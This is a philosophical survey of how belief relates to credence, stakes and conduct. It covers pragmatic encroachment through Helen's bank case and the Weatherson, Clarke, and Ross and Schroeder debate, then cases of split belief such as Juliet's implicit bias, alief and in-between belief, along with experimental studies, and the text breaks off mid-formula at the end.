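Examples about bank opening hours became standard in the theory of knowledge after Keith DeRose used one in 1992. Suppose Helen has a cheque to pay in before Monday. Joining the long queue on Friday would leave her worse off by 1 unit of whatever she cares about. Waiting until Saturday would leave her no worse off if the bank is open, and worse off by L units if it is closed. She saw it open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and her credence that it will open this Saturday is 0.95.

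To find the expected cost of waiting, we multiply each possible cost by her credence that she will pay it, and add the results: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × L. For any credence *c* that the bank will open, the expected cost is (1 − *c*) × L. Waiting is better than queueing if this is less than 1, which means that

*c* > 1 − 1/L.

If a closed bank would mean a small late fee, so that L = 10, the threshold is 0.9 and Helen should wait. If it would mean losing her house, so that L = 1,000, the threshold is 0.999 and she should queue, even though she is just as confident as in the first case.

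Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, holds that Helen believes the bank will open in the first case but not in the second. His account relies on conditionalising. To conditionalise on *p* is to treat *p* as certain and adjust one's other credences to fit, so that the new credence in any claim *h* is the old credence in "*h* and *p*" divided by the old credence in *p*. If Helen has a credence of 0.38 that the bank will open and it will rain, conditionalising on its opening gives her a credence of 0.38/0.95 = 0.4 in rain. Someone believes *p*, roughly, if conditionalising on *p* would change none of her preferences among the options that matter. More exactly:

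An agent believes *p* if and only if taking *p* as given changes none of their preferences between the options that matter, under any condition that matters. Formally, Bel(*p*) if and only if, for all options X and Y and every condition *q* that matter, X ≥ Y given *q* ↔ X ≥ Y given *p* and *q*.

Here "X ≥ Y given *q*" means that, on the assumption that *q* is true, she thinks X is at least as good as Y. If we leave *q* out for now, Helen's two cases come out like this:

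| | L = 10 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of queueing | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.5 | 50 |
| What she prefers | Waiting | Queueing |
| What she prefers given that the bank will open | Waiting | Waiting |
| Does she believe it will open? | Yes | No |

The condition *q* makes the test harder to pass. Suppose Helen is seriously wondering whether tomorrow is a public holiday. Given that it is, she would rather queue than wait, but adding that the bank will open reverses her preference. So she doesn't count as believing that the bank will open, even when L is only 10.

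Weatherson uses the words "that matter" to limit the relevant options to those the subject really has and takes seriously. He imagines a bet that costs him a penny if a statue does not wave back at him, and gives him eternal life in paradise if random quantum effects make it wave. He would take the bet, but on the assumption that the statue won't wave, he would rather keep his penny. If every imaginable bet counted, this change in preference would mean that he does not believe that statues don't wave, and hardly anyone would believe anything. He also considers the subject's options rather than the attributor's, a separate choice that other philosophers dispute.

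A simpler proposal is that believing *p* means having a credence in *p* above some fixed number, such as 0.9. Weatherson objects that any such number is arbitrary, and that a fixed threshold would count some people as believing two claims but not their conjunction. For example, someone with a credence of 0.92 in each of two unrelated claims would believe both, but her credence in their conjunction would be only about 0.85, which is below the threshold.

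His own account avoids this result for claims the subject is considering. If she believes both *p* and *q*, adding *q* to whatever else she is assuming does not change her preferences, and neither does then adding *p*, so adding both leaves her preferences unchanged. This is a limited kind of closure, which allows her to miss consequences she has never considered.

### Certainty within a context

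In *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, Moss describes a tension that any account of belief and credence has to resolve. Fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it, which suggests that belief requires a credence of 1. Yet it seems that no interesting kind of belief could require a credence that high.

Clarke's solution is that belief does require a credence of 1, but a person's credences depend on which possibilities she is taking seriously. Suppose that on Friday morning Helen isn't considering the possibility that the bank has changed its hours. The bank opens on Saturday in every possibility she has in mind, so her credence that it will open is 1 and she believes that it will. Then a colleague mentions that several branches have cut their hours. Her credence falls to 0.95 and she no longer believes the bank will open, although she has learned nothing about her own branch.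 Clarke would say that her context has changed but her underlying state of mind, which determines the possibilities she would rule out in each context, has not.

Stakes matter on this view partly because they affect which possibilities people take seriously. Clarke quotes an example from Robert Nozick, who believed that his new junior colleague was not a child molester and would have said so without hesitation. But if Nozick had needed someone to look after his young child for two weeks, he would have considered how probable it was that the colleague was one. A casual remark can also make someone take a possibility seriously when nothing is at stake, as it did for Helen.

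Clarke argues for this view from the platitude that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what she asserts. In one of his examples, which also involves a bank, Moe has been worrying all day that the bank may have stopped opening on Saturdays within the past two weeks. He asks Curly, who doesn't know about this worry and assumes that Moe just doesn't know the regular hours. Curly was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says, "Yes, they're open Saturdays." He has no opinion about whether the hours have changed since, but he is surely sincere.

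To explain why, Clarke looks at what a speaker means to achieve. Speakers rely on what they think everyone in the conversation already takes for granted, and try to narrow down the possibilities that remain. Curly thought he and Moe were both taking it for granted that the hours hadn't changed, and he meant only to tell Moe what they were. In outline, the argument is:

1. Someone who asserts *p* is sincere if and only if she believes *p*.
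2. She is sincere if and only if she believes what she means to get across, given what she thinks everyone takes for granted.
3. So, when she asserts *p*, she believes *p* if and only if she believes what she means to get across.
4. What she means to get across by asserting *p* varies with what she thinks everyone takes for granted.

Therefore, what it takes to believe *p* varies in the same way.

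For the fourth step, Clarke imagines Hugh, who has glimpsed a headline that Firefly won an election in Freedonia but doesn't know for which office. If Hugh said "Firefly won the election", he would convey that Freedonia has a new president if the conversation were about the presidency, or a new prime minister if it were about that office. He would be asserting the same thing each time, but he would have to believe different things to be sincere.

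The first step is the easiest to resist. Perhaps Curly is sincere because he believes that the bank is open on Saturdays *if its hours haven't changed*, and our platitude about sincerity leaves out the condition because it seldom matters. Clarke allows that the platitude may have exceptions, but thinks a theory of belief should preserve it in normal cases. He also admits that he has no argument against the view that only the beliefs we are currently asserting depend on context, though he finds it unappealing. Even philosophers who accept that belief depends on context might reject the claim about credence, as *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* does. Clarke defends that claim in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), where he compares credence to an ellipse and belief to a circle, which is a special case of an ellipse.

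### Beliefs that make no difference to any choice

Weatherson's 2005 account has trouble with claims that have no bearing on what anyone is deciding. Weatherson thinks that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. But neither assuming that Caesar had breakfast nor assuming that he went hungry changes any of Weatherson's preferences, so Weatherson passes the test for believing each claim. Stalnaker's formula had a similar problem with Kublai Khan's wife.

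Weatherson's first solution was to count believing and not believing as options too, and to stipulate that people prefer to believe a claim that passes the original test only if their credence in it is above 0.5. This rules out the hungry Caesar. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, reply that it still counts far too many claims as beliefs. Their character Flip knows that an American penny lands heads with a probability of 0.5005. His credence that the next American penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads is therefore just above 0.5, and the claim makes no difference to anything he cares about. On Weatherson's account he has to believe it, but surely he could have no opinion.

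They also object that the account cannot explain why false beliefs are mistakes. If Helen has a credence of 0.95 that the bank will open and it stays shut, she can reasonably say she only thought it very likely. But someone who believed it would open was wrong. A credence of 0.95 doesn't become a mistake just because it was high enough for Helen's purposes.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story*, accepts both objections and changes his account. He now thinks that to believe something is, roughly, to be willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. His example is Sully, a fan of the Boston Red Sox who remembers that they won baseball's World Series in 2004. A stranger offers him a free choice between two bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully sees that the second bet can't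 do worse and might do better, so he takes it. His friend Mack takes the same bet, but he first wonders whether the year was really 2004 and decides that it very probably was, so only Sully took the 2004 result as given.

Sully's reasoning illustrates the first of two conditions that Weatherson now places on belief, which he thinks are roughly sufficient together:

- There is some possible decision in which the person would take *p* as given.
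- For any question she is currently interested in, she would answer it in the same way whether or not someone told her to assume *p*.

The first condition replaces the rule about credences above 0.5. Flip would never ignore the possibility of tails when making a decision, so under this condition he doesn't believe that the penny will land heads. The condition also explains why false beliefs are mistakes, because someone who takes a falsehood as given leaves the actual situation out of her reasoning.

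Under the second condition, whether someone believes a claim still depends on the stakes. When L = 1,000, Helen answers "Queue" if someone asks what she should do, and "Wait" if they tell her to assume the bank will open. Because these answers differ, she doesn't believe the bank will open, though she might take it as given when planning a walk through town.

Weatherson now refers to questions because his old comparison of options implied that people lose beliefs too easily. Suppose a shopper sees two equally convenient cans of chickpeas, each with the same tiny chance of being out of date. He has no preference between them, but he would slightly prefer the left one if he assumed it was in date. The 2005 formula implies that he doesn't believe the left can is in date, or the right one either. Weatherson replies that the shopper is asking which can to take, not which has the higher expected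 value. Similarly, if a friend offers to pay in Helen's cheque for her, she no longer needs to ask whether queueing is better than waiting, so she can go on believing that the bank will open.

Weatherson has also become more cautious about how closely belief follows a person's interests. He imagines a stubborn man who uses the same street directory for hiking as for driving, although he knows it shows few trails and almost nothing about the terrain. We could say his beliefs *should* change with what he is doing, but they don't. Weatherson thinks most people do adjust, easily and predictably, and that for them a change of interests can itself be a change of belief. He says he is less confident of this than of most other claims in the book.

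### Can a bet take away a belief?

Ross and Schroeder's best-known objection is about the stability of belief. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if it is and dies if it is not. She sensibly refuses, because she is not certain enough to risk her life for a penny. On both the 2005 and 2024 versions of Weatherson's account, she stops believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam when she considers the bet. Ross and Schroeder find this implausible, since the offer gives her no evidence about steel.

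Helen can lose her belief in this way even when she isn't risking a catastrophe. If the inconvenience of queueing is *k* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − *k*/L. Suppose that L is only 10, but the queue gets so short that the inconvenience falls to 0.01. The threshold rises to 0.999, as it did when she risked losing her house, and she no longer counts as believing that the bank will open on Saturday. It seems odd that a shorter queue on Friday could make her lose a belief about Saturday.

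Ross and Schroeder propose instead that believing *p* involves a default disposition to treat *p* as true in reasoning. People need such dispositions because they could never finish a decision if they considered everything that might go wrong. Renzo, who is choosing between two trains, ignores the possibility that a scanner will reject his ticket. If he included this 1 in 10,000 chance in his calculations, he would choose the same train. He would then be acting as if his ticket would work, but he would not be treating the claim that it will work as true. Weatherson now agrees with them that what goes into a person's reasoning matters, and not only the choice they make.

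A person can set aside a default when a mistake would have very bad consequences. Stella's bet would then be like the acting class that made a woman carry an umbrella on a day she expected to be sunny. The bet stops Stella from relying on her belief but doesn't remove the belief. Ross and Schroeder add that people would waste effort if they dropped beliefs whenever the stakes rose and formed them again when the stakes fell.

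Weatherson replies that this makes Stella incoherent. She knows that if steel is stronger, the bet will give her a free penny, which she would like. So if she believes that steel is stronger, she should be able to infer that taking the bet will get her the penny. Either she fails to draw this very simple conclusion, or she rationally turns down something she believes would benefit her and cost her nothing. He admits that it sounds strange to say that she loses her belief, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

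Ross and Schroeder could answer that Stella is incoherent only if she has to reason from her beliefs in every decision, and that a default is meant to let her sometimes reason from her credences instead. Their view also fits better with how Stella would respond if her daughter asked which material was stronger while Stella was still thinking about the bet. She would say "steel" at once, and it would seem odd to say that she didn't believe it. Weatherson's view has the advantage when someone's caution affects most of what she does. If Stella were a safety inspector and almost never took it as given that a certain beam was strong enough, we might doubt that she believed it was, even if she readily said so over lunch.

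Both sides can agree about what Stella would say and do in each setting and how confident she is, but they disagree about whether refusing the bet counts against her believing the claim. They defend their answers with general principles about rational belief, so their dispute alone doesn't show that choosing the settings is a judgement about what matters.

Clarke says he doesn't need to answer Ross and Schroeder directly, because they offer a rival explanation of how people act, while his argument is about what people sincerely assert. But on his view too, Stella would lose her belief if the bet made her take seriously the possibility that Styrofoam is stronger. He can say that her underlying state hasn't changed, which makes the loss less dramatic.

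### How much confidence does "believes" require?

These philosophers all assume that believing something is a fairly strong commitment. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that the ordinary words "believe" and "think" require much less. If a television pundit says "I think Tranmere will win the league", she may mean only that Tranmere is more likely to win than any other team. With enough teams in the league, her credence could be far below 0.5, and she would be foolish to assume Tranmere will win when planning anything.

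Part of their evidence is that "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. They also point out that "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". "Want" and "like" work the same way, but stronger words such as "need", "love" and "is certain" do not, which suggests "think" is one of the weaker words.

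Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that people often say "I believe" to soften a claim rather than to describe their state of mind. A sentence can also be acceptable because of what it hints at. When Abraham Lincoln supposedly asked Thaddeus Stevens whether a certain senator would steal, Stevens said that the man would not steal a red-hot stove. If the senator would in fact have found a way to steal the stove, the remark was literally false, but Stevens still made his point. Similarly, "I believe it's raining" might be a good way to express a tentative opinion even if the speaker doesn't, strictly, believe it.

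Clarke's main reply is that even if "believe" and "think" are weak, English has several other ordinary expressions for attributing belief that don't count as weak by his opponents' tests. So common sense could include a strong notion of belief even if those two verbs don't express it. He acknowledges that this answers an objection to the strong notion but doesn't prove that people have it.

Weatherson is interested in the state of mind that amounts to knowledge when all goes well, whatever English speakers call it. The pundit can't reasonably think she *knows* that Tranmere will win. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, notes that philosophers who discuss norms of belief often specify that they mean "outright" belief rather than a mere degree of belief.

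This is a fair way to choose a subject, but it makes ordinary belief reports poor evidence about how stakes affect belief. While Helen queues on Friday with her house at risk, a friend could naturally say, "She thinks the bank's open tomorrow, but she isn't taking any chances." On a weak reading of "thinks", this is true because Helen considers it likely that the bank will open. Ross and Schroeder could accept it on a strong reading too, since they hold that someone can keep a belief while declining to rely on it. Weatherson has to say that the friend is using "thinks" in the weak sense.

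## When speech and conduct disagree

A credence of 0.95 that the bank will open on Saturday can explain both why Helen says it probably will and why she still queues on Friday. But sometimes no degree of confidence fits everything a person says and does.

Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She has argued for this many times, sincerely and forcefully. Yet when she looks round her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever remark surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one, although her black students make them just as often, and this bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable than she does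 for other applicants. She may know all this about herself. Sometimes she makes a point of interpreting black students' comments generously, and ends up patronising them.

Tumulty rules out the easy explanation that Juliet thinks her university admits black students who were badly taught at school. If she thought that, she could expect weaker work from them without thinking them less intelligent. Tumulty imagines a first-year student from a racial minority asking an older one whether Juliet is "one of those professors who just thinks the white kids are smarter".

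Frances knows when Harry's birthday is, but she was overwhelmed with work and let it pass. She isn't angry with him. She doesn't think his birthday is in August, or seem to have any other conflicting belief about the date.

### Taking people at their word

Intellectualists say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, and that Frances believes Harry's birthday is on 13 April. Saul Kripke stated a principle in 1979 that supports their view: if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "*p*", then she believes that *p*. He called it the disquotational principle because it lets us remove the quotation marks. The principle is hard to give up, since we learn other people's opinions mostly by asking them.

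Kripke also showed that the principle causes problems even when we consider only what people say. His character Pierre grows up in France and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie". He then moves to a shabby part of London, learns English from his neighbours and rejects the sentence "London is pretty", without realising that the two names refer to the same city. If we translate his French sentence into English, the principle implies that he has contradictory beliefs.

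Juliet also counts as believing in equality on Cohen's definition of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. But when she judges individual students, it seems true to her that this one isn't very bright, and that the next one isn't either. If she believes whatever seems true to her, she has a general belief in equality and dozens of particular beliefs that fit badly with it.

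Aaron Zimmerman argues for intellectualism from the way we criticise people. He describes someone who absent-mindedly takes her rubbish to where the bin used to be. It would be wrong to call her ignorant, or to offer her arguments that the bin has moved. Similarly, there would be little point in showing Juliet research she already knows well. Schwitzgebel replies that some other reactions suggest the opposite. A colleague could fairly criticise Juliet for what she assumes about black students, and nobody who had watched her teach would praise her for her deep egalitarian convictions.

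If Juliet does believe in equality, something else must cause her reactions to students. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) introduced a new kind of mental state for such cases, the alief. An alief is an "innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus", and it combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Gendler's best-known example is the Skywalk, a glass-floored platform over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, but they tremble because the view triggers an alief with roughly the content "long way down, dangerous, get off". On this account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

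Gendler distinguishes belief from alief by how each responds to evidence. If an engineer told visitors that the glass had cracked, they would immediately stop believing it was safe, but an engineer's assurance that it was sound would not stop them trembling. She thinks that beliefs should change as soon as our overall evidence does, while aliefs change only as our habits change.

Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. After parking in a new place, he may automatically walk the right way when he leaves the office. Someone's spontaneous reactions to messages may change as soon as she learns that "LOL" doesn't mean "lots of love". He also suspects that Juliet's considered opinion is tied to her politics and would change slowly if the evidence changed.

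### Unspoken intelligence

The idea behind Gendler's argument is that reflexes and habits are too crude to be beliefs. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, states the argument like this:

1. All beliefs are appropriately sensitive to evidence.
2. Only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are appropriately sensitive to evidence.

Therefore, only those states are beliefs.

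He replies that no reading of "appropriately" makes both premises true. If a belief has to respond to all the evidence, or respond immediately, many sincere opinions don't count as beliefs. For example, Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Hearing about slaughterhouses doesn't change what he says, but visiting one would. Thomas, who is studying set theory, has seen a watertight proof that some infinities are larger than others, but has to read it several times before he accepts it.

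If a belief only has to respond to some evidence, then states that a person can't put into words may also count as beliefs. A baseball fielder can't say where the ball will land, but he watches it and runs to the right place. Careful reflection isn't always more sensitive to evidence than unreflective judgment. Halberstadt and Levine found in 1999 that basketball experts predicted results less accurately when they had to analyse their reasons first.

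Another version of the argument appeals to inference. Stephen Stich pointed out in 1978 that people seem to follow rules of grammar that they can't use in reasoning. A linguist might believe that Noam Chomsky is wrong if English has a certain rule. She might follow that rule whenever she speaks and still have no idea whether he is wrong. Levy argues on similar grounds that implicit biases are not beliefs, because they feature in inference only patchily.

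Marley-Payne accepts what Stich says about grammar, but denies that all unspoken states are so isolated. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court. He then hit hard to the other side twice, forced a weak reply and won the point with a sharply angled shot. He had no time to deliberate, but he was using what he knew about Nadal's speed, his own strokes and the state of the court. The beliefs that people can state are patchy too, as the puzzle about "dreamt" showed.

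We still have to ask whether Juliet's bias works more like Federer's plan or like a rule of grammar. Marley-Payne cites a 2008 study in which white students became less biased while they shared a room with a black student, which looks like learning from experience. He also cites a 2001 experiment that reduced people's bias by exposing them to admired black people and disliked white people, but this is weaker support. Anyone can pick out admirable or unpleasant members of any group, so the examples gave participants no good reason to change their minds about either group. The change in their reactions is therefore more what we would expect from an association than from a belief. Marley-Payne's argument shows that Juliet could have a belief she would never state, but it doesn't show that her bias is such a belief.

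### Letting conduct decide

David Hunter would say that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, as a smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't want it. This answer gives the people who deal with Juliet what they most need to know, since her students see how she treats them every week and may never hear her argue about equality. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would be inclined to attribute the racist one.

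However, if Hunter is right, Juliet could truly say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false". This sounds almost as odd as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". Schwitzgebel mainly objects that Hunter leaves out how Juliet reasons, which side she takes in arguments and how shocked she is by open racism. Rejecting a claim as false is also one way of not treating it as true, so he thinks nobody can be alienated from a belief they fully have.

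This approach is even less convincing for Frances. On 13 April she does no more about Harry's birthday than a new colleague of his who has never wondered when it is. But as Tumulty points out, Frances might remember if she walked past some birthday cakes in a bakery window. The colleague couldn't learn the date from seeing the cakes.

### Two beliefs, or one that shifts

Brie Gertler, Eric Mandelbaum and Cristina Borgoni have each argued that people like Juliet can have contradictory beliefs. Keith Frankish, in a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, gives a good reason for this. If we knew about only one side of Juliet's life, we would readily call the state behind it a belief. He also observes that both sides can show in speech and in conduct. Juliet's convictions may lead her to campaign for fairer grading policies, and her bias may show when she remarks that a student isn't very bright.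 On his view, one belief guides her when she consciously recalls it, and the other the rest of the time.

Borgoni argues that contradictory beliefs also explain why Juliet seems irrational. If she only half believed in equality, it is less clear why she would be in conflict with herself.

It is puzzling, though, that two obviously contradictory beliefs can survive together. Frankish suggests that they belong to two separate systems of reasoning. Marley-Payne thinks that people's minds are divided in more than two ways, and prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task. Juliet would then believe in equality for the purpose of debating it but not for grading essays. This description is close to Elga and Rayo's tables, and would be more useful to her students than hearing that she believes both things.

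Schwitzgebel has a similar complaint. He thinks that once we have described how Juliet acts like an egalitarian and how she doesn't, saying that she believes both only adds confusion. Mandelbaum would disagree. On his representational view, whether she has stored both is a further fact, and it may explain how she behaves.

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some cases a person's confidence changes with the context. Juliet would be sure of racial equality in a debate and much less sure of it in front of a new class. This explanation seems natural for Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month but drives towards it on each of the next two mornings.

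But people keep their beliefs when they fall asleep or think about something else, so we still have to say what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it. She can also show both attitudes at once, for example by agreeing with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality while giving it too low a mark.

The relevant-settings view is compatible with what is right in Rowbottom's suggestion, but it doesn't require Juliet's belief to keep changing. Even while she mows the lawn, Juliet is disposed to defend equality in debates and to underrate black students in class. Anyone attributing a belief to her has to decide how much each disposition counts.

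### Albahari's test

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for one answer to all these cases. On her view, sincerely endorsing a claim is enough for believing it if the person generally follows norms of rationality. The right pattern of action and feeling is also enough. A person can therefore believe something they reject. To find out whether they do, Albahari asks how they would act and feel, given their desires, if they believed the opposite of what they say.

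Someone who steps onto the Skywalk with butterflies in her stomach and a big grin isn't behaving as if she might fall to her death. Albahari says this person believes the Skywalk is safe and has an alief that makes her hesitate. But a woman with a phobia of heights feels that her life is at risk and tries hard to get off. Albahari concludes that this woman believes both that the Skywalk is safe and that it isn't.

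She bases this on what she thinks each state is for. Beliefs track how things are and combine with desires to guide action. Aliefs get us ready to react quickly, so an alief can make someone's steps unsteady but can't by itself keep that person off the platform.

Albahari thinks Juliet has contradictory beliefs too, because she behaves just like someone who thinks black people are less intelligent. People with milder biases may have only an alief. For example, psychologists have found that white Americans tend to identify an ambiguous picture as a gun faster if they have just seen a black face. Someone could show this effect in a laboratory and treat people equally everywhere else.

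The test may be harder to pass than Albahari suggests. If the woman with the phobia believed that the platform was dangerous, she would presumably shout at the children standing on it. If she is happy for her own children to walk across, she isn't acting quite as that belief would lead her to. Schwitzgebel thinks that a man trembling on a glass floor still believes it will support him, because his behaviour departs from that belief in only a few ways. Juliet's behaviour departs from her stated opinion in many ways, including how she judges essays, remarks and job applicants. So the case for attributing a second belief is stronger for Juliet than for the woman with the phobia.

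### Neither yes nor no

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing in racial equality and not believing in it. He compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Anyone who wants a careful general description has to be told when it crashes. In the same way, someone organising a debate can say that Juliet believes in racial equality, and the older student can warn the younger one that she doesn't. He thinks each report can be fine for its purpose, but neither is quite right as a general description of her.

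Tumulty supports this view by arguing that a yes or no answer about what Frances believes can't account for ordinary forgetting. If we say she doesn't believe that Harry's birthday is on 13 April, we treat her too much like his new colleague, or like someone who has the wrong date. If we say she does, we have to explain why she didn't act on the belief, and Tumulty thinks we would then have to attribute another state that interfered. If that state had the content "not Harry's birthday today", Frances would be mistaken rather than forgetful. If it had the content "Harry, not important", she would have forgotten for a reason, but people sometimes just forget.

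Tumulty thinks philosophers go wrong here by assuming that failing at one mental activity always means succeeding at another. A man who fails to be faithful has succeeded in having an affair, but someone who can't carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing another song.

This is a good point, but someone who thinks Frances does have the belief can also use it. On Elga and Rayo's approach, the date was available to her for answering questions about Harry but not for planning her day. Her workload explains why she didn't think of it, so we don't need to suppose she had any conflicting attitude to Harry. Juliet is a better example of in-between belief because her lapses aren't failures of memory. She can have racial equality firmly in mind and still be surprised when a black student says something clever.

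Tumulty also argues that we use attributions to influence people as well as to describe them. Someone might say "You really want to quit smoking" to a friend who is searching her bag for a cigarette, hoping the remark will help her live up to it. If every such remark must be true or false, people who encourage each other this way often say things that are plainly false. But if people can be in between having an attitude and lacking it, the remark may be not yet true without being false.

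Schwitzgebel's view conflicts with the position, held by most philosophers, that knowing something requires believing it. It is natural to say that Ben knows the bridge is closed even while he is driving towards it. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows this, but denies that knowledge requires full belief. He regards knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency, and someone can have the capacity to use information without tending to use it.

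### Knowing without believing

Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested whether others share this intuition. They used an old example about a student, here called Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. She panics when she hears that time is nearly up, can't recall the date and correctly guesses 1603. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, report that 87 per cent of one group said Kate knew the answer, but only 37 per cent of another group said she believed it.

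Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also described a well-meaning liberal professor who is implicitly biased against some of her students. Sixty-three per cent of participants said she knew these students were as capable as the others, but only 23 per cent said she believed it. The professor is very like Juliet, and most participants did not give the answer intellectualists would give.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that these questions led people to think about what was consciously in someone's mind. They changed the question about Kate to ask whether she still believed the answer in the sense that she held the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. About 60 per cent then said that she both knew and believed it. But with this wording, Rose and Schaffer more or less told people to count stored information as belief, so the answers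 don't show whether people normally do. They attribute the result for the professor instead to the effect of moral considerations on people's answers.

Buckwalter and colleagues think people have two concepts of belief. A thin belief requires only that someone represent a claim as true and store it as information. A thick belief also involves something like emotionally endorsing the claim, openly agreeing with it, or promoting a cause that makes sense if it is true.

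They tested this on 329 people using a story about Karen, whose parents taught her at home that the sun goes round the earth. Karen still holds this view but gives the correct answer in a university physics exam. In one group, 11 per cent said she believed that the earth goes round the sun. In a second group, who read that she later told friends she couldn't deny the evidence, 61 per cent said so. A third group read the original story but was asked whether Karen thinks "at least on some level" that the earth goes round the sun, and 66 per cent said yes.

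Both increases have simpler explanations. Someone who reads that Karen can't deny the evidence may conclude that she has changed her mind. And "at least on some level" seems to make people more willing to agree, whatever the verb. When Buckwalter and colleagues put the same phrase in front of "know", 80 per cent of 64 new participants said that Karen knew the earth goes round the sun, compared with 47 per cent of the third group, whose question about knowledge didn't include the phrase.

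Even if the distinction is real, it doesn't settle how to describe Juliet. Openly agreeing with a claim is one of the things that can make a belief thick, and Juliet constantly agrees that people are equal, so it is hard to say that she has only a thin belief in equality. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* applies the distinction to the dispute about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, and argues that the dispute rests on an ambiguity. On this view, someone could have a thin belief that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong and not be moved by it at all.

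### When words outweigh deeds

In other experiments, what a person says has counted for much more. People with Capgras syndrome insist that someone close to them has been replaced by an impostor, but usually go on living with the supposed impostor and don't call the police. Many philosophers have doubted that they believe what they say. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, told 121 members of the public about Don, who has a brain injury and says that his wife Katherine is an impostor. Some heard that he still ate and slept with her, and others that he refused to. In every group, at least 90 per cent said that he believed or thought she was an impostor.

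In a second experiment, 202 people read that Don still shared his meals and his bed with Katherine. Some read that he called her an impostor only once, and others that he said it every day. They rated statements about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with these average results:

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
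| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

The averages of 0.19 and −0.35 are too close to zero to count as agreement or disagreement. People who read that Don repeated his claim every day tended to agree both that he thought Katherine was an impostor and that he thought she was his wife. In a third experiment, each participant rated both an impostor statement and a wife statement. Among the 27 asked what Don thinks, both averages were positive, at 1.63 for impostor and 0.70 for wife. The 28 asked what he believes tended to agree only with the impostor statement. Rose and colleagues conclude that people are willing to attribute contradictory attitudes, but we can't tell from two averages how many individuals agreed with both statements.

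The 137 participants also described Don's attitude more often as belief than as imagination. Among those offered "at least on some level thinks" and "is just imagining", 90 per cent chose the first. When the options were "actually believes" and "just imagines", 63 per cent chose the first.

These results don't clearly support intellectualism. If Don says something once and never repeats it, readers may think he has changed his mind, but if he says it to his wife every day, saying it is itself a regular way of treating her. His other behaviour is also not very strong evidence against the belief, because a man could eat and sleep beside someone he thought was an impostor if he liked her and had nowhere else to go.

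Repeating a claim also had less effect when the speaker wasn't ill. In a further experiment with 120 people, Don told his boss that the boss was a foreign spy. If Don had a delusional disorder, agreement that he believed this rose from 3.53 to 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 when he said it every day instead of once. If he was merely passionate about mystery novels, it rose from 3.37 to 4.27, just above the midpoint, perhaps because people thought he was joking.

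Most participants thought Don believed what he said, that his wife was an impostor, but did not attribute an egalitarian belief to the biased professor. This may be because academics have an obvious social motive for saying that all students are equally capable, whereas a man has little to gain by telling his wife she is an impostor. Participants may have attributed whichever belief best explained all of a person's behaviour, including what he said.

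### Beliefs that explain what people do

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied how people choose among beliefs that might explain someone's behaviour. They showed 41 Americans animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. After each one, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use them. The researchers compared these rankings with three quantities from a mathematical model:

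- **Accuracy** is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player has done.
- **Informativity** is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the puzzle but hasn't worked out anything from the player's moves.
- **Causal relevance** is how far the belief accounts for the player's latest moves.

The model calculates causal relevance from three probabilities. Necessity is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and sufficiency is the probability that she would have acted as she did with it. Normality, *N*, is how likely she was to have the belief in the first place, given what had happened earlier. Then

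causal relevance = [(1 − *N*) × necessity]ᵃ × [*N* × sufficiency]ᵇ,

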